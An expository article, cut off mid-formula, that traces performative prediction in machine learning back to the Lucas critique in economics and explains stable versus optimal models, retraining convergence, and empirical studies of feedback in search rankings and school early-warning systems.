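# Performative prediction and the Lucas critique

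## The Lucas critique and how it reached machine learning

Performative prediction occurs when deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. A bank that rates a loan applicant as risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation service that reports an empty road sends drivers onto it. The topic became a branch of machine learning theory in 2020, when Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues released *Performative Prediction* (revised in 2021), which formalized a model's effect on its own data.

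In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that relationships estimated under one policy do not reliably predict the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, long predates performative prediction and closely resembles it, but the historical link between the two is looser than one might guess.

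### Lucas's argument

Economists of the 1960s and 1970s relied on large statistical models of the economy. These were systems of equations, estimated from past data, for household spending, business investment and wage growth. Economists compared policies by entering hypothetical paths of taxes or government spending into the equations and calculating the results. The models included the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Simulations with the major models implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

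With the letters changed to avoid a clash with machine learning, the structure that Lucas attacked is

s′ = F(s, p, B, e)

Here s is the current state of the economy and s′ is its state in the next period. Policy variables such as tax rates are written p, and e is a random shock. B is the set of behavioural parameters, which describe how people respond, such as the share of extra income that households spend. The economist estimates B from past data and then tries different values of p.

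The procedure works only if B stays put while p changes, and Lucas saw no reason why it should. The numbers in B summarise decisions, and people made those decisions in the light of what they expected. A household that expects a tax cut to last will spend more of it than a household that expects the cut to end next year. To hold B fixed is to assume that people's views of the future stay the same whatever the government actually does. Lucas therefore described policy as a rule with parameters λ, and let behaviour depend on the rule:

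p = G(s, λ, u)

s′ = F(s, p, B(λ), e)

where u is another random disturbance. A change in λ now has two effects. It changes the policy variables, which the old models could handle, and it changes B(λ), which they left out. Data from before the change contain only the old value of B.

An illustrative example with invented numbers makes the trap visible. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, follows

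unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

so that only surprise inflation lowers it. For years inflation has hovered around 2%, and people expect 2%. Putting 2 in for expected inflation gives

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

An economist with data from those years will recover this line, and it will fit well. It predicts 3% unemployment at 6% inflation. If the central bank raises inflation to 6% to get this result, unemployment may fall to 3% for a while. Then people come to expect 6%, the surprise disappears, and unemployment returns to 5% with inflation three times as high as before. The line has moved up to 8 − 0.5 × inflation. In Lucas's terms, λ is the inflation rate that the bank aims for, and B(λ) includes the intercept, 5 + 0.5λ. The estimated intercept was 6 only because the bank had been aiming for 2%.

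In Lucas's own model, the slope can also change. Suppliers sell in many separate markets, and each sees only the price in its own. A supplier who sees the price rise has to guess how much of the rise is general inflation and how much is extra demand for the product. When the general price level is more volatile, the supplier attributes more of any rise to inflation and increases output less. A government that starts using inflation more actively would therefore weaken the output response it hoped to exploit.

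Policy can also have a larger effect than a model predicts, as in Lucas's example of an investment tax credit. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits as though firms took every change to be permanent. But a temporary credit gives firms a reason to buy equipment now, before the credit expires. Assuming a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas calculated that a credit that comes often and never lasts would raise the desired stock of capital about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that stays off for five years on average and on for one, the increase would be about 4.5 times as large. These figures are rough because they assume that firms adjust fully within a year, but an error of that size would make most policy advice unreliable.

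Lucas called the forecasting record of these models a success, and concluded that his point was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting but "fundamental" for comparing policies. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and shifted the intercepts whenever recent errors ran in one direction, which let them follow a slow drift in B without knowing its cause. A model maintained this way can forecast the next quarter very well and still be useless for evaluating a policy that nobody has tried. The problem can still affect short-term forecasts. For example, when a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households hold their spending fairly steady, so the share of disposable income they spend jumps at once.

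Lucas also thought the problem could be partly solved. If a government changes its rule openly and people understand the new one, economists have some hope of estimating the function B(λ) from past data. He saw no hope of doing so for unannounced, improvised changes, with existing models or any conceivable later ones. Much of the profession responded to the critique with microfoundations, which are assumptions about individual behaviour from which economists derive the response of a whole population.

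Lucas wrote that most of his essay was already implicit in work by Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman, and he credited Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen with anticipating parts of it. Keynesian economists questioned whether the critique explained why unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s. That dispute is about how large the shifts in B were and doesn't challenge the critique's logic.

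### The fixed distribution in supervised learning

Supervised learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns from examples to predict an outcome from features. For a lender, the features x might be an applicant's income and number of credit lines, and the outcome y whether the applicant later defaults. A model turns x into a prediction by means of parameters θ, adjustable numbers such as the weight on income. (Lucas used the letter θ for what appears above as B.) A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model is on one example z = (x, y), for instance by the squared gap between prediction and outcome. Training means looking for the parameters with the lowest expected loss over a distribution D, the population of examples from which the data come:

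choose θ to minimise E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D

This formula assumes that D does not depend on θ, meaning that using a model does not change the data. The modeller can therefore compare a thousand candidate models on the same data. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 survey, still lists this independence among the basic assumptions of supervised models.

In their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) use an old tax to illustrate the failure of an "unspoken stability assumption". In 1696 William III of England wanted to tax people according to their wealth, but an income tax looked too unpopular. His advisers decided to count windows instead, which was statistically sensible because richer families tended to live in houses with more of them. People then bricked up their windows, and one row of houses in Edinburgh had no bedroom windows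 at all. The correlation between windows and wealth weakened because the government had begun to use it.

Assuming a fixed D in machine learning, like assuming a fixed B in the models that Lucas criticised, lets the analyst try out new choices on old data. In Lucas's setting, households and firms respond to the policy rule, and the statistical model is only a tool for choosing that rule. But when a lender approves loans by score, the model is itself the rule that applicants face, so changing θ changes the policy. Perdomo and colleagues therefore let the data distribution depend on θ, through a function that they call the distribution map. They also observed that practitioners usually treat the resulting shifts as a nuisance and retrain the model on newer data. Lucas's forecasters did something similar when they adjusted their intercepts.

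### Can a published forecast come true?

Well before Lucas, economists had worried about a narrower version of the problem, in which people react to the forecast itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace this worry to Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory. In 1928 Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that influenced the outcome. He thought the problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions about nature.

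Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. The same year, Herbert Simon studied elections, where a poll can draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani separated public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody else sees them. All three asked whether a public prediction could still be right after people had reacted to it.

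For a single number, the argument needs only school calculus. Let the forecast ŷ be a share between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes ŷ. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. Because the outcome also lies between 0 and 1, the gap R(ŷ) − ŷ cannot be negative at ŷ = 0 or positive at ŷ = 1. If R is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump, the gap must be zero for some ŷ, and that forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the reasoning to several quantities at once.

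In an invented election with an underdog effect, a candidate's vote share is R(ŷ) = 0.65 − 0.3ŷ, where ŷ is the published forecast. The candidate gets 47% if the forecast is 60%, and 53% if it is 40%. A forecast of 50% is accurate. An accurate forecast must exist in this example because R is continuous, but there may be none if R jumps. For example, if the candidate's supporters stay at home whenever the forecast is 50% or more, leaving 45% of the vote, and otherwise turn out in force and deliver 55%, every forecast is wrong.

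So Morgenstern's impossibility claim was too strong, but the reply to it also had limits. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 results also showed that a correct forecast exists but gave no practical way to find it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) supplied a method for cases in which predictions affect outcomes but not features. The method does not require continuity, because the forecaster may randomise. In the election with the jump, a forecaster who switches at random between 49.9% and 50% would, over many such races, be right on average. Perdomo also proved that forecasts can match outcomes in this sense and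 still explain none of the variation in them.

This literature connects to Lucas through Muth. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe Grunberg and Modigliani's paper as the start of a change in economic theory, and cite Muth's 1961 article on rational expectations, the assumption that people's expectations agree with the true probabilities. Lucas built his examples on that assumption, but he asked a different question. A forecaster who finds the fixed point knows what will happen under the present rules once the forecast is published, but someone choosing between 2% and 6% inflation needs to know what would happen under rules that may never have been in force.

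### Goodhart's law and the record of citations

Machine learning researchers first took up the problem as Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes that the popular version of the law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is a later generalisation by Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart's law describes the breakdown of such relationships but does not explain it. Lucas argued that they break down because people make the best decisions they can in circumstances the policy has altered, and his equations indicate where the change will appear.

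In *Strategic Classification* (2015, presented at a conference in 2016), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues started from Goodhart's law, which they called a classical principle of financial policy making. They did not cite Lucas. Their opening example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which predicts success well until parents learn of the rule and buy an attic full of unread books. They set out to design classifiers that would withstand this kind of gaming.

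Lucas is missing from the founding paper of performative prediction too. The revised version by Perdomo and colleagues cites 42 works, none by Lucas, Goodhart, Morgenstern, Simon, or Grunberg and Modigliani. They did know that the phenomenon had been studied outside computer science. Their abstract describes performativity as well studied in policy-making, and they cite *Do Economists Make Markets?*, a 2007 volume on the performativity of economics. But they built their framework by starting from the training problem of supervised learning and making the data distribution D depend on the model parameters θ, not by deriving it from Lucas's equations.

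*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), by Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight, cites Goodhart and Lucas together, alongside work on strategic classification. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes Lucas in its survey of related work, along with strategic classification and performative prediction.

The founders of performative prediction began connecting it to the Lucas critique in 2021. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) wrote that people's reactions to a decision rule can disrupt the patterns behind it, and that "a similar conundrum" in macroeconomic policy had driven the work on microfoundations that followed Lucas's critique. In the epilogue of their textbook, Hardt and Recht warned that modelling change over time does not solve the problem, because the models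 Lucas criticised were already dynamic. They argued that Lucas had questioned whether the evidence behind a model would still hold after the recommended action was taken. Perdomo made the strongest claim in 2025, writing that the problem of predicting events which respond to predictions "lies at the heart of the famous Lucas critique".

A reference list is weak evidence of what its authors had read, and some of them may well have had Lucas in mind from the start. But in the published record, the framework came before the acknowledgement of Lucas. Calling performative prediction a descendant of the Lucas critique therefore describes a similarity in argument more than a direct derivation.

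## How a model's effect on its own data is defined

Perdomo and colleagues define a distribution map, which gives, for each set of model parameters θ, the distribution D(θ) of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model. For example, a lender's choice of scoring rule can change outcomes, if higher interest rates cause defaults, or features, if applicants close credit lines to improve their scores. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that in the 1954 work on public forecasts, only the outcome could respond to the forecast.

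A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters now appear twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. To keep the two roles apart, write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the expected loss of model θ on the data that follow from deploying model φ. Performative risk is then Risk(θ, D(θ)), and "the best model" can mean two things:

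- θ_S is performatively stable if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ.
- θ_O is performatively optimal if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ.

The first definition compares all models on the data that θ_S produces. Retraining on those data gives θ_S again. The second compares each model on the data that model produces. If D does not depend on θ, both definitions reduce to ordinary supervised learning.

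Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model never provide evidence against it, even when another model would do better. This makes stability much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a modeller can confirm stability with data from a single deployment, but confirming optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would produce.

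### A coin that responds to the prediction

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, retell the example as a story about loans. An applicant has one feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and either repays (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0). The lender's model predicts repayment with probability 1/2 + θX. The actual probability is

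P(Y = 1) = 1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the effect of the feature itself and ε is the strength of the feedback. The feedback is self-fulfilling because a favourable prediction makes repayment more likely, perhaps by making credit cheaper. The loss is the squared gap between Y and the prediction.

Let μ and ε both be 0.2. Before the model has any effect, 70% of applicants with X = 1 repay, as do 30% of the others. A model fitted to these data has θ = 0.2 and reproduces both rates exactly. When the lender deploys it, the repayment rate for X = 1 rises to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.74, but the model still predicts 0.70. This is a simple example of the failure Lucas described. The estimate was right for the conditions that produced the data, but using it changed those conditions, so more data from them would not have helped.

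A lender who refits the model after deploying θ will get μ + εθ. The stable model solves θ = μ + εθ, so θ_S = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. It predicts that 75% of applicants with X = 1 will repay, and 75% do. To find the optimal model, expand the performative risk:

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

This is lowest at θ_O = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 1/3. The optimal model predicts a repayment rate of 83.3% for X = 1, but the actual rate is 76.7%. Its loss is still lower than the stable model's, even though the stable model's predictions match the resulting repayment rate.

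Expected squared loss is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the true rate q, plus the variance of the outcome, q(1 − q). The variance remains even for a forecaster who knows q exactly. It is greatest when q is 1/2 and shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1.

| Model | θ | Prediction for X = 1 | Actual rate for X = 1 | Squared gap | Variance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
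| Fitted to old data | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.0016 | 0.1924 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model gives up some calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, to make outcomes more predictable. The model in the first row had an expected loss of 0.21 on the old data. A lender who watched only the loss would see it improve to 0.194 and would not notice that the predictions had stopped matching the repayment rates.

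In the 1954 setting, this split between stable and optimal could not arise, because the outcome followed with certainty from the forecast and a forecast that came true had no error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner attribute the split to the use of parametric models, which may be unable to predict perfectly even when their predictions are kept private. In the coin example, chance alone seems to be enough to cause the split, since the linear model can express the true repayment rates exactly.

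### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the two routes to a low performative risk with an identity. If φ is the model now in use and θ a candidate to replace it, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Reducing the first term means fitting the current data better, which they call learning. The bracket measures what the lender gains or loses because the data change when θ replaces φ, and they call using this effect steering.

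Suppose the lender in the example uses the stable model and is considering the optimal one. On current data, the optimal model has a loss of 0.1944 against the stable model's 0.1875, so any ordinary validation test would reject it, and a lender who only learns from current data will never switch to it. But deploying it moves the repayment rates further from one half, which lowers its loss by 0.0111 to 0.1833.

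An earlier paper, *Performative Power* (2022), drew the same distinction and tied steering to a firm's power over the people it makes predictions about. A lender whose scores barely affect anyone has an ε close to zero and little to gain from steering.

The people whose behavior the model changes may not benefit. In the loan story, the optimal model raises repayment among applicants with X = 1 from the original 70% to 76.7%, and lowers it among the others from 30% to 23.3%, so about seven in every hundred of the second group default who would otherwise have repaid. The squared loss still falls, because defaults that the lender can predict add little to it. A deployer can choose a loss that rewards good outcomes directly, as Perdomo noted in 2025, but the definition of optimality does not require this.

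### How far apart stable and optimal models can be

Perdomo and colleagues proved that under three conditions the two kinds of model lie close together. The first condition limits the strength of the feedback. The map has sensitivity ε if, for all θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

where W is the earth mover's distance: the least work, in probability times distance, that it takes to reshape one distribution into the other. The second condition is that the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit. The third is strong convexity, which requires a number γ > 0 such that

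ℓ(z; θ′) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

In words, the loss as a function of the parameters curves upwards everywhere, and lies above each of its tangents by at least the last term. A larger γ means a steeper bowl, whose lowest point moves less when the data shift. Under these conditions, every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

In the coin example, the sensitivity equals ε, which is 0.2. The squared loss has γ = 2, and L is also 2 if θ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore 0.4, while the actual distance between 0.25 and 1/3 is about 0.08. A bound of 0.4 is not very useful when the whole range is 1. The result is most useful when feedback is weak, because it then justifies relying on retraining alone.

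When feedback is strong, the justification for relying on stable models no longer holds. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stressed that stable models can be far from optimal in performative risk, PR(θ), and studied how to minimise that risk directly. This is hard because PR(θ) can be concave even when the loss is strongly convex.

ε may also not always be small, or even finite. Perdomo's 2025 paper mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed threshold. A tiny change in the prediction can then change what happens to a student. Jessica's 2021 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, suggests that people who oversee a model may stop trusting it if an update conflicts with what they have come to expect. A small change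 in the parameters could then have a disproportionate effect on their decisions.

### Accurate predictions with bad results

An example in Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that a prediction that comes true may be worth very little. The example has a single yes-or-no event with no features. If the published probability p is at most 0.5, the event happens with probability p + 0.01, and if p is higher, it happens with probability p − 0.01. No single forecast is exactly right. But if a forecaster picks at random between 0.5 and a number slightly above it, the event happens half the time, as forecast. These predictions pass any test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike.

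Their performative risk is 1/4, the same as for forecasting a fair coin toss. A forecaster who announces 0 makes the event happen only 1% of the time and has a risk of 0.01. Perdomo presents the calibrated forecast as the worst available in this example, although always announcing 0.49 is very slightly worse, with a risk of 0.2501. The sensitivity bound does not apply, because the response jumps at 0.5. Perdomo also proved that for yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, suitably calibrated predictors are performatively stable, but this stability does not guarantee a low risk.

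In medicine, a model's effect on its own data can harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a hospital that has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to treat fewer of them. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves treatment for the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping. They die sooner, as predicted, and the difference in survival between the two groups grows.

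A hospital that checks the model afterwards will find that it separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. The usual measure of this ability is the AUC, which is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, some harmful deployments raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. A helpful deployment can also make a model look worse. If schools use a model to find students at risk of dropping out, and their help works, fewer of the flagged students will drop out and the predictions will look less accurate.

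Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is calibrated on the historical data and stays calibrated after doctors start using it to decide on treatment, then each group of patients either gets the same treatment as before or gets a different one that makes no difference to the outcome. The proof assumes a deliberately simple setting, with one two-valued feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. The logic is the same as in the coin example, where a prediction of 0.70 cannot be right both before and after it has an effect. They recommend testing models used for treatment decisions in trials that randomly give some caregivers access to the model and compare patients' outcomes.

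That comparison needs a group without the model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the original framework, by Perdomo and colleagues, considers only situations in which some model is in use. Its definitions can rank models against each other, but they cannot express the effect of deploying a model compared with deploying none.

### The framework beside Lucas's equations

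Deploying θ corresponds to changing the policy rule λ in Lucas's critique, so forecasting itself becomes an intervention. Perdomo and colleagues define D(θ) in causal terms, as the distribution that results from setting the model to θ, as an experimenter would. This may differ from the distribution one sees by observing whichever models happened to be in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that macroeconomists worried about one central forecast of the whole economy, whereas in performative prediction many individual predictions change individual lives, and these changes add up to the shift in the population.

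D(θ) corresponds to behaviour under a policy, but it is coarser than Lucas's B(λ). Lucas's equations separate a rule's direct effect from people's response to it, whereas D(θ) gives only the combined result. For example, defaults may rise after a bank deploys a new model because the bank charges higher interest rates, or because applicants have learned to make their finances look better than they are, and D(θ) does not distinguish between these causes. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the bank could deal with the first by including the interest rate in its predictions, while the second is harder to fix.

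Lucas needed something that stays the same when policy changes, because otherwise past evidence would be useless. In his equations, this is the function B. Its value changes with λ, but the relationship between the two does not. Perdomo and colleagues give the map D the same role by assuming that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. Lucas expected a stable relationship because people choose the best response to the circumstances they foresee. Perdomo and colleagues instead postulate D without a mechanism, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner count this simplicity as a virtue.

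The drawback is that a model nobody has deployed is hard to evaluate. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) points out that minimising performative risk requires counterfactual extrapolation, a judgement about what would happen to the data if θ changed. This is Lucas's problem of finding B(λ) for an untried λ. A sensitivity bound limits how far the data can move but doesn't determine the direction. To learn more, a modeller has to deploy trial models or assume a mechanism, for instance that individuals choose their best response to the rule.

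The assumption of a fixed map can also fail because the world changes for unrelated reasons. Lucas allowed for this, and gave technological change as a source of drift that has nothing to do with policy. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add such drift by mixing two distributions:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t

P_t is an outside influence that varies over time, and α_t is its weight. The stable and optimal models therefore also change over time. The part of the data that responds to the model still follows a fixed map.

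A more serious gap, from Lucas's point of view, is that the basic framework has no memory. In the earlier inflation example, if people's expectations close half the remaining gap each year, unemployment after the move to 6% inflation runs 3%, 4%, 4.5% and so on, all under the same policy. A map without memory has to assign a single distribution to the 6% policy, so it can describe the first year or the eventual outcome but not the path between them. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, removed this restriction. In the notation of *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), the next distribution depends on the current one as well as on the model:

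D_{t+1} = T(D_t, θ)

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models.

Expectations are different from memory. In Lucas's account, people respond to what they believe about future policy, and the basic framework has no term for belief. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues come closest to adding one by letting an institution show people one model while using another, so that the data follow the model shown. In the loan example, a lender could display θ = 0.5, which predicts certain repayment for X = 1, and privately use θ = 0.3. The repayment rate for X = 1 would then be 80%, exactly as the private model predicts, and the lender's risk would fall to 0.16, below the 0.1833 it could achieve at best by displaying the model it uses.

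Lucas had reached the opposite conclusion about openness, writing that policy makers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence". The two results rest on different assumptions about belief. The lender profits from the false display only while applicants believe it, and applicants with the rational expectations that Lucas assumed would not keep believing it.

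## When retraining settles down and when it does not

When the data shift, most organisations fit a new model to more recent records. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues wrote this habit down as an algorithm, which they call repeated risk minimization. Deploy a model θ_t, collect the data that follow, find the model with the lowest expected loss on those data, deploy it, and start again:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_t))

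The modeller does not need to know the distribution map, only to observe its output for the model in use. In the coin example, refitting after deploying θ gives 0.2 + 0.2θ. Suppose the lender begins with θ = 0, a model that gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying:

| Round | Deployed θ | Prediction for X = 1 | Actual rate for X = 1 | Distance from the stable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
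| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.748 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.7496 | 0.002 |

Each model predicts the repayment rate that resulted from using the previous model. The rate changes less with each retraining, so the predictions get closer to the actual rate, and θ approaches the stable value of 0.25, not the optimal value of 1/3.

### Why weak feedback makes retraining converge

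Whether this works in general depends on the shape of the loss and on how strongly the data respond, which is measured by the sensitivity ε. In the coin example, ε is 0.2 because raising θ by 0.1 changes the outcome for 2% of applicants, which shifts the distribution by an earth mover's distance of 0.02.

Training looks for parameters at which the gradient, the slope of the expected loss in each parameter, is zero. The smoothness of the loss, β, limits how much the gradient can change when the parameters or a data point move by one unit. If β is small, a modest shift in the data can change the gradient only slightly.

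Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that if the loss has smoothness β and strong convexity γ, and if ε < γ/β, then exactly one stable model exists and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The proof compares two lenders who start from different models, with G(θ) standing for the model that retraining produces after θ:

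1. One lender deploys θ and the other θ′. By the definition of sensitivity, their data distributions differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖.
2. The first lender retrains and gets G(θ). At that model, the gradient on the first lender's data is zero.
3. On the second lender's data, the gradient at G(θ) may not be zero, but smoothness keeps it below β times the distance between the distributions, or εβ‖θ − θ′‖.
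4. Strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum. The second lender's minimum, G(θ′), must therefore lie within (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖ of G(θ).

If εβ/γ is below 1, a round of retraining always brings the two lenders closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then gives a single model that retraining leaves unchanged, and repeated retraining leads to it. (The full proof also covers minima at the edge of the permitted range.)

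In the coin example β and γ are both 2, so the bound on the factor is 0.2, which equals the rate in the table. At that rate, an initial error of 0.25 falls below 0.001 in four rounds. If the factor were 0.9, it would take 53 rounds, and a lender who has to wait a year or more to see who defaults might never reach that accuracy. The theorem also assumes that the modeller sees the whole distribution each round. For finite samples, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining ends up near the stable model if ε < γ/(2β), but their proof requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data.

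### A case without a stable model

Retraining can fail completely when a small change in the model makes the outcome jump. In an example from the 2020 paper, the model is a single forecast θ between 0 and 1, the loss is (y − θ)², and the outcome y is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 if θ is lower. A forecast of 0 makes the outcome 1, so the modeller retrains and forecasts 1. That makes the outcome 0, and retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever. No forecast is stable. The optimal forecast is 1/2, which always differs from the outcome by 1/2.

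This map has a jump, so no finite ε describes it. Even a smooth response doesn't guarantee that retraining settles down. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues showed that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, it can fail even when the feedback is very weak.

They also simulated a lender that retrains its model, using 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset. Each record had 10 features, and about 45% of the records came from people who had defaulted. Applicants could manipulate three of the features: their use of credit lines, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. Whenever the lender deployed a model θ, each applicant shifted those features by −ε times the corresponding weights in θ. This lowered the predicted risk of default but did not change whether the applicant defaulted.

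Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Of the values the authors tried for full retraining, only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition. They also tested a variant that needs less computation because it takes only one small step towards the new minimum each round. It also converged for small ε, although none of the values met the stricter condition they had proved for it. The conditions therefore guarantee convergence but can be much stricter than necessary. The simulation used real records, but the authors chose how borrowers responded and how strongly, so it does not show how borrowers actually behave.

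### How strong is the effect in deployed systems?

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how users responded to a real system. Their question came from an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. They built a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them, choosing the arrangement at random for each query. Between September 2023 and January 2024 they collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google, from 85 participants.

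Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. In the 3.2% of events where shopping boxes appeared, a one-place demotion combined with ads and boxes reduced the top result's clicks by 66%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that such an effect gives a lower bound on a platform's power to steer its users, since the platform could also choose arrangements that nobody tested.

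In every order that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. They concluded that all the rankings were "close to performatively stable". A search engine that learned only from average clicks would keep roughly the same order, whichever of these orders it started from. Under the conditions of the 2020 theorem only one model can be stable, so the finding suggests that search does not meet them. Google's original top result still drew more clicks in first place than the other results did there, so the clicks contained some information about relevance.

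The experiment measured the immediate effect of a single change. It did not estimate ε or follow a search engine through rounds of retraining, and the researchers assumed that a rearranged page did not alter how people behaved on later searches. They recruited the participants personally, so the result might have been peculiar to this group, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place demotion in the United Kingdom, which makes that less likely.

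The evidence from Wisconsin's schools is much less clear. From 2012 to 2023 the state ran an early warning system that estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time and labelled the student as low, moderate or high risk. A high-risk label was supposed to prompt the school to help the student graduate on time, making the prediction wrong. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this happened by comparing students just on either side of the cutoffs between labels. These students are nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would be caused by the label.

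They estimated that labeling students high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised their chance of on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6; 1,888 students). Labeling them moderate-risk instead of low-risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.1; 2,746 students). Both intervals include zero, but they also include effects large enough to matter a great deal. About five points separate a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation from one at the 85th. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites Wisconsin as a real case of a jump at a cutoff, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that a jump occurred.

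A search ranking affects users directly, whereas a risk label has an effect only if someone at the school reads it and acts on it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded how Wisconsin's schools responded to the scores. The state retrained its models every year, but on data that was several years old, because it had to wait for students to finish school. The 2020–21 model for eighth-graders was trained on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. In the simple retraining algorithm, by contrast, each model is trained on data that already reflects the previous model's effects.

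### Strong feedback and a stable signal

If feedback in search is as strong as the experiment suggests, a theory limited to small ε leaves out some of the most important applications. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, makes this point and replaces the limit on feedback with an assumption about what outcomes contain. Suppose a platform predicts how long people will watch each video x, and shows videos with high predictions more prominently. When it deploys the predictor f, the average watch time is

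αf*(x) + b f(x)

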